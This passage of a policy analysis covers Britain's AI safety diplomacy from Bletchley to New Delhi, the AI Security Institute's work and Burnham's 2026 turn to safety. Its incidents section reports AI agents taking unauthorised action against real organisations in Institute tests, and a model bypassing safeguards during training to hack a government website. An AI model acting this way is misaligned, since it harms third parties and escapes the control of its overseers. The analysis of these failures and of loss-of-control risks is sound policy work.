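Britain's £58 million contribution covers the whole programme, which Britain and its partners launched at Bletchley. The government gave no separate figures for the new projects, so it is impossible to tell how much of the money was new. The announcement closest to Bletchley's original purpose came on the last day of the British visit, when Lammy and Narayan named new funders for the Institute's alignment research grants.

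Britain then signed the closing declaration. The Embassy of India, Belgrade's *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026) lists 87 endorsing states, including the United States, China, Russia and Iran, as well as the European Union and a United Nations agricultural fund.

The New Delhi Declaration has seven themes, which the Indian hosts called "chakras", and uses the word "voluntary" ten times. Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) judged the week "big on investment, thinner on binding commitments". The signatories recognised "the importance of security in AI systems" and of voluntary, industry-led measures. They did not mention weapons, cyber-attacks, loss of control, the Safety Report or the network of national testing institutes. They took note of an "International Network of AI for Science Institutions", which is separate from the testing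 network and pools research capacity.

Britain's decision to sign the New Delhi text makes its refusal to sign in Paris harder to defend. No 10 had objected that the Paris text was unclear about governance and weak on national security, but the New Delhi text is at least as weak on both. One obvious difference is that the United States also signed in New Delhi, according to the American technology news site MeriTalk, so a British signature could not annoy the Trump administration.

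Ministers may have had other reasons. They wanted good relations with India, and a declaration that mostly "takes note" of voluntary schemes commits its signatories to very little. But the contrast strengthens the suspicion that the American position influenced Britain's decision in Paris more than No 10 admitted.

### Who comes next

The next summit will be in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027. According to the Swiss Federal Office of Communications' *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026), its two priorities are using AI for prosperity and fostering "trustworthy, responsible and safe use". Swiss ministries are preparing the event with Fabiola Gianotti, a former head of CERN, the European particle physics laboratory. The Swiss Federal Council's *Federal Council sets out strategic direction for the Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) puts the cost at about 6 million Swiss francs, somewhat over £5 million. Hosting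 a summit on this scale is therefore a cheap way to gain influence for a year.

The Swiss announcements do not give Britain a role in organising the summit. Switzerland's partner is the United Arab Emirates, which will host in 2028, according to BOOM's *Swiss President Announces Geneva As 2027 AI Impact Summit Host*. In October 2026 the Swiss president, Guy Parmelin, also called India "a key partner". He said his government was still "exploring how cooperation with key partners could be structured", according to The Tribune's *President Guy Parmelin hails India's leadership at AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026). Britain therefore still has time to ask for a role.

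Britain can expect an invitation to the Swiss summit for now, because Switzerland intends to invite the countries that have already hosted, according to cash.ch's *Rösti möchte KI-Gipfel als Rahmen für Debatte in der Schweiz* (2026). Switzerland would rather have the ministers responsible for AI attend than heads of government, hoping this will make the discussions more concrete.

Albert Rösti, the Swiss minister in charge, favours minimal regulation. He aims for a joint declaration that governments would develop further a year later, according to Blick's *Albert Rösti pocht weiter auf minimale KI-Regulierungen* (2026). Carrying work over from one summit to the next would be useful, because the agenda has changed with each host. But some Swiss politicians want more than a declaration. Swissinfo's *Schweiz soll Risiken bei KI-Gipfel 2027 in Genf ins Zentrum stellen* reported that MPs from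 all six groups in the lower house have asked the government to put global AI risks at the centre of the summit and to work towards results that others can verify. British ministers who wanted to revive the Bletchley agenda would find allies among these MPs.

### The International AI Safety Report

Britain's longest-running contribution between summits is the secretariat that supports Bengio and about 100 scientists on the Safety Report. The cost to Britain is unclear. The report's first full edition came out in January 2025 and the second in February 2026, each shortly before a summit.

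Officials can use the Report to learn where scientists agree and differ. It is probably most valuable to governments without their own testing institute. The Bletchley summit had also given it an audience of national leaders, but that audience shrank at the summits in Paris and New Delhi.

If Britain withdrew, the scientists could carry on, and another government might take over the secretariat. Canada would be a natural choice, since Bengio works there. But no treaty obliges any country to take it over, and the Report could easily miss an edition while governments discussed who would pay.

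### A network for measuring AI

The network of national institutes that grew out of the Seoul summit made Britain its coordinator at a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The other members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore and the United States.

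They also changed its name from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. *Global AI safety network latest to drop 'safety' from name* (Hersey and Yoo, 2025) placed the change in a wider trend. Britain and the United States had already removed "safety" from the names of their own institutes, so the new name probably made it easier for both to stay. American membership mattered more than the word "safety" because most of the leading developers are American.

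The network's main job is to make tests comparable, which is difficult because institutes can run the same test differently. If a model has a 20% chance of completing a hacking task on each attempt, an institute that allows one attempt has a 20% chance of recording a success, while an institute that allows ten independent attempts has an 89% chance. Both have tested the model correctly, but one government may be told that it is fairly harmless and the other that it is dangerous.

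In 2026 the members met in Seoul and completed their first guide to good practice. It is for third-party evaluators, organisations that test models they did not build. The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes what the guide covers:

- how to define the purpose of a test and choose suitable tasks
- how to keep the settings and scoring comparable
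- how to improve the way testers use a model until it performs as well as it can ("capability elicitation")
- how to keep logs and find errors in a test

A tester who neglects capability elicitation may report that a model cannot do something it could do with better instructions or tools. A more patient criminal might then find the capability that the official test missed.

The Institute also shared an Engineering Playbook with the other members, and three of them published papers on unsolved problems. Singapore's institute wrote about testing whole AI systems in realistic conditions, not just the models inside them. The Canadian institute argued that evaluators should publish as much as possible about their methods, except details that could help someone misuse a model or spoil the test by ending up in a later model's training data. France's institute advised testers with few resources to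 first ask which decision a result could change, then start with light tests and go deeper only if those found something.

The network does not depend on Britain alone. If Britain left, another member could coordinate the meetings, and evaluators could keep using the published guide. But the network would lose one of its most experienced testing teams just as it turned to AI agents, which it plans to cover in further guidance. It already lacks China, whose best models are only months behind the American ones in cyber tests. The guide is also advisory, and no developer has to accept a test that follows it.

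### The Alignment Project

Labour's main addition to this work is the Alignment Project, a grant programme that the AI Security Institute launched in 2025. According to its *Our priority research areas*, the Institute was looking for research on how to prevent an AI system from doing something dangerous even if it tries, and on how to design systems that do not try.

The programme began with more than £15 million, according to its partner CIFAR, the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research. By the end of the New Delhi summit it had over £27 million. About a fifth of that, £5.6 million, came from OpenAI, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* (2026).

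AISI received over 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries, shortlisted 101 and funded 60, so fewer than 8% of applicants succeeded. The winners are in eight countries, and their grants range from £50,000 to £1 million, with an average of about £450,000. The programme can also give them computing power and regular advice from AISI's scientists, which university researchers may find harder to obtain than money.

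The government did not say how much of the £27 million comes from Britain. The other funders include public bodies in Canada and Australia, the philanthropic organisation Schmidt Sciences, Amazon Web Services, Anthropic and Microsoft. Sharing the funding lets Britain support more research with the same money, but it also means AI companies are helping to pay for research into the faults of their own products. The selection process offers some protection, since outside experts reviewed the full proposals and a moderation board assessed them.

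In February 2026 ministers promised a second round of grants for that summer. The AI Security Institute's website at first gave the same date. A later page, *The Alignment Project*, says the Institute is "unlikely to run a similar program in 2026", though it expects to offer other academic grants. The page gives no reason for the change. The extra £120 million ministers announced for the Institute in October could fund another round many times over, if they choose to spend it that way.

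Without the Institute, the other funders could still award grants separately, but researchers would lose the single application process, shared computing and scientific support. For the hundreds of applicants rejected in the first round, a cancelled second round has much the same effect as a British withdrawal.

### The agreement with Australia

Britain has also made agreements with individual countries. In May 2026 it signed a memorandum of understanding that links the Institute with a new Australian AI Safety Institute. They plan to research emerging risks together, share what they learn about models, develop good testing practice and exchange staff, according to ITPro's *UK and Australia agree to work more closely on AI security*, which mentions no budget.

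Australia has more to gain at first, because the British team has been testing models since 2023, but the Australian institute contributes by helping to fund the Alignment Project. If Britain ended the agreement, the main loss would be the staff exchanges, since the two institutes would still meet through the network. The agreement is less useful for the problem the Institute faced a few months later, because Australian cooperation cannot restore access to an American model that Washington wants to keep from foreign testers.

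### The companies' promises from Seoul

The 16 companies that accepted the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in Seoul had until the Paris summit to publish their safety frameworks. Several did so, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The summit should have been used to compare the frameworks and ask the remaining companies for theirs, but the French programme did not include this, as RUSI's commentary noted. The Paris declaration mentioned the commitments only in passing, and the New Delhi declaration mentioned neither the commitments nor the shared risk thresholds promised in Seoul.

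Publishing a framework was also easier than judging whether a company had set sensible thresholds and whether it kept to them when it was in a hurry to release a model. The Seoul text did not make anyone responsible for these judgements, and by November 2026 Britain had not done so either.

Britain was well placed to publish a review of how companies were keeping the commitments, since it had announced them jointly with South Korea and did not need a host's permission. The Institute would have been an awkward choice to write it, because it relied on many of the same companies for access to their models. Ministers could have asked an independent panel, much as Sunak's government had asked Bengio to lead the scientific review. The cost would have been small, which again suggests that a shortage of money does not explain the lack of follow-up.

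### Political leadership or technical work

Britain was always going to lose some of its political leadership, because the summits change host each time and their agenda was already widening in Seoul. But Labour's choices sped up the loss. It refused the Paris text without publishing the wording it wanted instead, and a year later it went to New Delhi to promote growth and signed a declaration that contained even less about frontier risks.

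Campos and Touzet read the Paris refusal more generously at the time. They thought that the refusal, together with Britain's continued funding of research, could show a willingness to "defend the Bletchley legacy". They suggested dividing future summits into two tracks, so that one group of governments could continue the work on frontier AI while a larger group discussed the technology's public benefits. If that failed, governments might need a new forum. Their model was a Geneva conference in 1955, where governments on both sides of the Cold War shared technical knowledge about civilian nuclear energy. Those contacts helped create a lasting forum for discussing nuclear risks.

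The generous reading became less convincing when Britain signed the New Delhi declaration, which had no separate track for frontier AI among its seven themes.

A better defence of Labour is that technical work, such as a sound method for testing models, stays useful for longer than declarations signed by ministers. The network also kept American and European institutes working together while their governments disagreed in public about regulation. A small country without its own institute can gain more from a free testing guide than from attending a summit.

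But Britain did not give up diplomacy in exchange for technical work. The Institute, the Safety Report and the plan for the network all date from the months when Sunak was also convening leaders. Labour kept this technical work and added the Alignment Project, but did much less diplomacy. The technical work does not seem to have required that reduction, since different people do the two jobs and neither costs much compared with the AI budget.

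The network can help testers agree on how much a model would help someone build a biological weapon, but only governments can decide how much help is too much and make a company hold back a model that exceeds the limit. After Seoul, the summits stopped calling on governments to do this. The Manchester Compact, the G20 agreement on AI that Burnham proposed in November 2026, would bring such questions back to national leaders in a forum where Britain, as president, would again set the agenda.

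## Why safety returned to the centre of government in 2026

AI was a "largely peripheral" issue for Andy Burnham when he became prime minister on 20 July 2026, according to the Financial Times, as quoted in The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* On 30 November he told MPs that the technology had reached a "tipping point", and Associated Press (2026) reported that controlling it would be the main goal of Britain's year leading the G20. In the four months between, AI agents had broken into real organisations, and a cyberattack had forced the welfare ministry to take services offline. Government scientists had also warned Burnham that safety methods might not keep up with the technology.

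### The end of DSIT

Burnham began by abolishing DSIT, a reorganisation that had little to do with safety. Civil Service World's *Burnham merges DBT with DSIT and gives ‘digital’ back to DCMS* (2026) reported the change on 21 July, before officials had settled where the government's digital service would go.

Verdict explained that a combined department could link research to jobs and industry, and that a powerful business secretary could win more money for science. Neither reason concerned the dangers of frontier AI. In the Cabinet Office, the Institute joined a new AI Taskforce and the officials responsible for AI in public services.

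The move did have one advantage for safety, because it partly separated testing developers' models from courting their investment. But Kanishka Narayan was AI minister in both the Cabinet Office and the business department. Verdict also listed AI regulation among the business department's subjects, so the officials most likely to write a frontier AI bill may now work for a department whose main purpose is growth.

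Critics feared that technology would get less attention. In August Chi Onwurah, chair of the Commons technology committee, warned that the departments taking over DSIT's work might lack the capacity to do it properly, according to Civil Service World's *Abolishing DSIT risks 'overloading' other departments, committee chair warns* (2026). Dwayne Stewart, an analyst at GlobalData, worried that AI adoption in government would slow.

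Safety returned to the centre of government, and Burnham gave much of the credit to Narayan's right to attend Cabinet. According to LBC's *Burnham warns AI could cause ‘significant harm’ without new rules*, he admitted in November that he "had to be persuaded" to give an AI minister that right and was now "extremely relieved" that he had. He had not planned a turn to safety in July, but by accident or on advice, he had given the Institute and its minister more direct access to No 10 just as the incidents began.

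### Agents on the open internet

On 28 July, eight days after Burnham took office, the AI Security Institute's security team noticed unusual data leaving its research systems. The Institute's *Incident Report* explains that testers had set AI agents a cyber security challenge, with open internet access and some safety filters switched off. They ran the challenge 122 times across several models, and in 10 of those runs an agent took unauthorised action against real people or organisations. Staff contained the incident within roughly an hour of discovering it and disclosed it a week later.

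Because the settings were permissive, the 8% figure does not show how often agents would do this in ordinary use. Whitehall probably still took the incident unusually seriously, because government scientists had seen it in their own laboratory and did not have to rely on a company's account.

It was also a change from the Institute's findings in December 2025. Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body* reported that the Institute's testers had needed several hours, instead of minutes, to find a "universal jailbreak", a general method of getting round a model's safety rules, and that no model had behaved harmfully of its own accord. Seven months later, the Institute could no longer make the second claim.

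Companies had similar failures. In July OpenAI revealed that one of its models had hacked a start-up. In September it emerged that another had bypassed safeguards during training and hacked an Australian government website for health statistics, according to AFP's *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*.

AI safety reached Prime Minister's Questions on 9 September. That day Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10%, LBC's *PM acknowledges AI ‘risks’* reported. He was responding to Jacob Coxon, a colleague who had resigned with a similar warning. Nobody can calculate such a probability reliably, but politicians find these estimates hard to ignore when they come from people building the technology.

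Burnham gave a mild answer in the Commons, agreeing that AI posed risks to national security and adding that it "could be the source of solutions". Darren Jones, a former Cabinet Office minister, wanted a new international treaty on superintelligence. The Cabinet Office replied that no country could tackle the risks alone, but promised only more testing and evidence-based policy.

Later that month Burnham said he would put AI at the top of the G20 agenda. Tom Ough argued on the website UnHerd that it had taken the November cyberattack and a letter from the Institute to get Burnham "truly exercised" about AI. The attack and the letter may explain his urgency, but he had already chosen the subject two months earlier.

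### Narayan's speech and the Budget

On 12 October Narayan announced three kinds of measure in response to the incidents, according to the Emirati news agency WAM (2026). Officials would extend the use of frontier AI to defend government systems, after two pilots had helped find and fix more than a thousand potential weaknesses. They would also examine stronger legal protections and prepare for serious incidents involving autonomous AI. Only the first measure was under way, and it would increase the government's own use of AI. Narayan also confirmed that the Institute was evaluating the latest models, after work with developers and the American government.

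Ten days later, governments and companies around the world took websites offline after AI models found critical flaws in PHP, a programming language that many sites use, AFP reported. On 24 October, Chancellor John Healey announced the AI measures for his Budget of 28 October. He must have settled most of them before the PHP flaws were found, but the flaws made the measures easier to justify.

The table groups the sums in HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) as the Treasury did.

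| Purpose | Items | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Security | £165 million for biosecurity, including £100 million for an AI Biosecurity Lab; £120 million for the Institute; £70 million for a centre to find weaknesses in important computer systems; £60 million for cyber defence by AI agents | £415 million |
| British technology | £60 million for the Sovereign AI Fund; £60 million to buy research and development; £18 million for a chip design academy | £138 million |
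| Local growth and economic research | £30 million for local partnerships; £23 million for the AI Economics Institute; £15 million for a prize | £68 million |

The items total £621 million, two thirds of it for security. Healey also promised £10 million a year to study how AI will change jobs. The table excludes this because it may overlap with the money for the AI Economics Institute.

#### Growth and safety together

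The government kept its growth agenda as safety regained priority. The Sovereign AI Fund got more money, and the growth zones continued. The Treasury argued that Britain would gain from AI only if its infrastructure, public services and businesses could withstand attacks, and that security would give investors "confidence to build here". Peter Kyle had made much the same argument in Munich when he renamed the Institute.

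Some of the security money is also industrial policy. For example, £25 million of the cyber defence programme will go to British AI and security innovators through a challenge fund. The Biosecurity Lab will use AI to detect biological threats. OpenAI and Anthropic have offered it up to £200 million of credits to use their models, which could be worth twice the lab's public funding. The credits will make the government depend even more on companies whose products it has to test.

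Only the Institute's £120 million, less than a fifth of the package, pays directly for examining frontier models. The rest of the security money is mostly for protecting the country from what people might do with AI, or for using AI to deal with older threats.

#### What the £120 million and the £500 million cover

Ministers have used two figures for the Budget's spending on AI safety. One, £120 million, is for the Institute alone, to spend on testing, research and technical standards. The Treasury did not specify a period in its announcement. If the Institute spent the money evenly over three years, it would have £40 million a year on top of about £60 million already planned.

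The £500 million is a wider total from 10 Downing Street that covers testing frontier AI, cyber defences that use AI, and the protection of schools, hospitals and councils. The £120 million therefore appears to be part of it, so adding the two figures would probably count the £120 million twice.

The Treasury's October list does not fully account for the £500 million. The Institute and the two cyber programmes come to £250 million, or £415 million with biosecurity. The rest is probably for protecting schools, hospitals and councils, which had no separate entry in October. No 10 described the £500 million as additional to £200 million from the last spending review, but the Institute received £240 million in that review, so the two figures seem to cover different things. The £500 million is also separate from the Sovereign AI Fund's original budget, which was the same size.

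### The attack on the Department for Work and Pensions

In the last week of November, attackers struck the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), which pays state pensions and most benefits. Officials took some services offline as a precaution. By 30 November they had found no evidence that anyone had stolen personal data, and payments were continuing.

Burnham said the "speed and nature" of the activity indicated that the attackers had used AI tools. Investigators had not yet identified them. He also told MPs that organisations had reported more AI-assisted attacks to the National Cyber Security Centre in November than in the previous six months combined. IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* noted that he gave no breakdown. Without one, it is hard to tell how much of the rise came from organisations becoming better at spotting AI or more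 willing to report it.

People used AI to attack the DWP, so the attack provides little evidence about the danger Burnham went on to emphasise, which was AI escaping human control. But it affected a service that millions of people rely on. That week Narayan advised the public to open a second bank account in case of further attacks, The Week reported.

Burnham ordered an urgent investigation, an expert review of lessons from the DWP and a rapid check of every department's cyber defences. The attack also drew attention to doubts about whether the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would cover government services. Ministers promised an amendment, but it would only commit them to review whether the bill should cover those services.

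### The Institute's letter

On 29 November the Institute's directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, sent Burnham a four-page letter, which No 10 published the next day. Their main concern was recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds more capable AI without human involvement. The passages that Burnham and the press quoted form a short argument:

- AI companies already use AI to build their next models, and there is evidence that this is speeding up development
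- signs of recursive self-improvement may appear only after it has begun, according to UA.News' *British PM to create AI committee*, which relayed a report by Politico
- current safety techniques have "significant limitations", and there is "no reliable evidence" that they will be adequate for much more capable systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*
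- on the current course, AI could therefore advance "faster than the ability to oversee and control them", as de Zoete and Burnikell put it

They also noted warnings from several authorities and AI companies that the technology may already be crossing safety thresholds.

De Zoete and Burnikell called it "highly uncertain" how far AI would go in building AI, and described their conclusion the same way. A lack of evidence that safety techniques will work is also different from evidence that they will fail. Their second point makes waiting dangerous, because a government that wants proof before acting may get it too late.

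Burnham was somewhat bolder. In the transcript published by Byrne, he comments between two quotations that recursive self-improvement "has come a lot closer in recent months". The Straits Times attributed those words to the letter.

The Institute had measured a related trend. ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* reported that the length of cyber tasks AI could complete alone had been doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it was doubling in under five months, which raised annual growth from nearly threefold to more than fivefold. Later models were improving even faster. The Institute's figures measured AI's rapid improvement at hacking, but not its ability to do the research needed to design a better model.

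The quoted passages contain no request for a law, a new power or a pause. The proposals that followed were Burnham's, and he said he had also drawn on conversations with AI companies and other leaders. The Institute is part of the Cabinet Office, so this was advice from officials to their own prime minister, who chose to publish it. Burnham had spoken to Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind the day before the letter's date, so No 10 was probably already preparing an announcement.

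### The four guardrails

Burnham made his case to the Liaison Committee, which consists of the chairs of the Commons' specialist committees. He proposed four principles, or "guardrails", for an international agreement:

- people can tell when AI is going wrong and can intervene
- developers tell governments and the public about risks, and report incidents quickly
- independent experts can check how developers manage those risks, perhaps while working inside the companies
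- AI serves the public good and stays out of the hands of "bad actors"

Liam Byrne, whose business committee had published its report on AI less than two weeks earlier, welcomed the principles as similar to the committee's own. However, the committee wanted Parliament to make them legally binding in Britain.

The fourth principle requires a difficult choice about open-weight models. Burnham wanted developers to "concentrate these models in the hands of good actors", but anyone can download an open-weight model, whatever their intentions. Ough thought Britain could gain influence by building on such models. The leading open models are Chinese, so a G20 agreement would have to address this disagreement or leave it out.

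Burnham announced decisions and hopes together on 30 November. They had reached very different stages:

| Announcement | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| AI Cabinet committee chaired by Burnham | Decided |
| Reviews of the DWP attack and of departments' cyber defences | Ordered |
| Proposed international standards from the Institute | Promised before the next G20 meeting, in Miami |
| Access to the Institute's expertise for other countries and AI companies | Offered, and voluntary |
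| Openness from AI companies | Requested, with no penalty for refusing |
| The Manchester Compact, a G20 agreement on AI | An aim for the leaders' summit on 27 and 28 November 2027 |

Creating the Cabinet committee is the most important domestic decision, because departments with different interests in AI will have to settle their disputes in front of the prime minister. Liz Kendall had complained after leaving government that AI had never been a top priority there. The committee addresses that complaint in principle, but it can also consider AI's opportunities and is not required to put safety first.

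### What had changed

Money was still tight. The government's margin under its main borrowing rule was £15 billion, lower than a year earlier. The US position had not changed either. In September, the Associated Press reported that President Donald Trump had written that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". Since safety returned to the agenda under Burnham in 2026 despite both pressures, neither was probably enough on its own to keep it off Starmer's in 2025.

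The clearest change was in the evidence. In 2025 ministers knew what models could do in tests, but by September 2026 they knew that agents had attacked real targets without being told to, including during the Institute's own work. These incidents came before Burnham's promise about the G20, so they are a more likely cause than the letter or the DWP attack.

AI companies had also changed their message. Burnham told MPs that even some people in the laboratories thought "intervention is needed". On the day he spoke, Amodei published an outline for legislation that would require risk assessments and let the government block unsafe models. He also suggested that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successor, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*. Anthropic had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks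 to improve security and alignment.

Amodei has a commercial interest in regulation, since rules can burden a leading company's rivals. He also rejected a complete pause, while Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman, said the answer was to ban AI too powerful for humans to control. Even so, Amodei's proposals made Burnham's position much easier, because a prime minister who feared that talk of safety would drive away investors could point out that the head of a leading developer wanted stricter rules than he did.

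Burnham's position mattered less, but it helped. He had not spent two years promoting the Action Plan. The G20 presidency also gave Britain control of an international agenda for the first time since Seoul, though another prime minister could have used it to focus on trade or debt.

Burnham's turn to safety shows that Starmer could have kept up Britain's diplomacy on AI safety in 2025, despite tight budgets and a hostile White House. But most of Burnham's measures cost little and did not bind American companies. He has not tried to pass a frontier AI law, so his record does not show that Starmer could have passed one without unacceptable consequences.

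### Doubts about the turn

The most serious criticism concerns the lack of new powers. Stuart Harvey, chief executive of the data company Datactic, told ITPro that laboratories were unlikely to open themselves to inspection voluntarily, and that Britain should consider making transparency "a condition of operating here". At the Liaison Committee, Byrne said that Anthropic had recently redacted much of the evidence an evaluator published on how the company used AI to keep AI safe. He asked whether the laboratories would accept Burnham's principles. Burnham replied that he was talking to the laboratories and that some were worried themselves.

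Australia's government had gone further three weeks earlier, on 10 November, when it announced compulsory safety requirements for frontier AI companies, including independent evaluation, prompt incident reports and a new regulator to enforce them, according to Piper Alderman's *Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026). These were still proposals. But Australia, like Britain, is a close American ally that relies on foreign models, so neither the alliance nor that reliance rules out a law.

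An Australian parliamentary committee has since suggested that companies training models abroad could meet the requirements through the network of national AI institutes. Britain coordinates that network, so its Institute might do compulsory testing for Australia while its testing for Britain remains voluntary. The British government says countries should agree on safeguards before it introduces a dedicated law.

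Commentators also questioned Burnham's motives. Andrew McDonald of Politico wrote that Downing Street felt it needed to "show that it has a grip on the issue". Ough gave Burnham some credit for changing his mind but thought it "reflects poorly on him that it has taken this long". Burnham has admitted part of this, saying he had needed persuading to bring an AI minister into Cabinet. His promise in September and the money in October are good evidence that the November announcement was more than a response to one bad week.

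The date of the Manchester summit is harder to defend. If the length of the cyber tasks AI can complete keeps doubling in less than five months, it will have grown more than fivefold by the time the leaders meet. Burnham accepted that waiting until November 2027 would be too late, and said work would begin at once with the Institute's proposed standards. Publishing them before the Miami meeting would give governments something specific to argue about almost a year before the summit, but companies could still ignore them.
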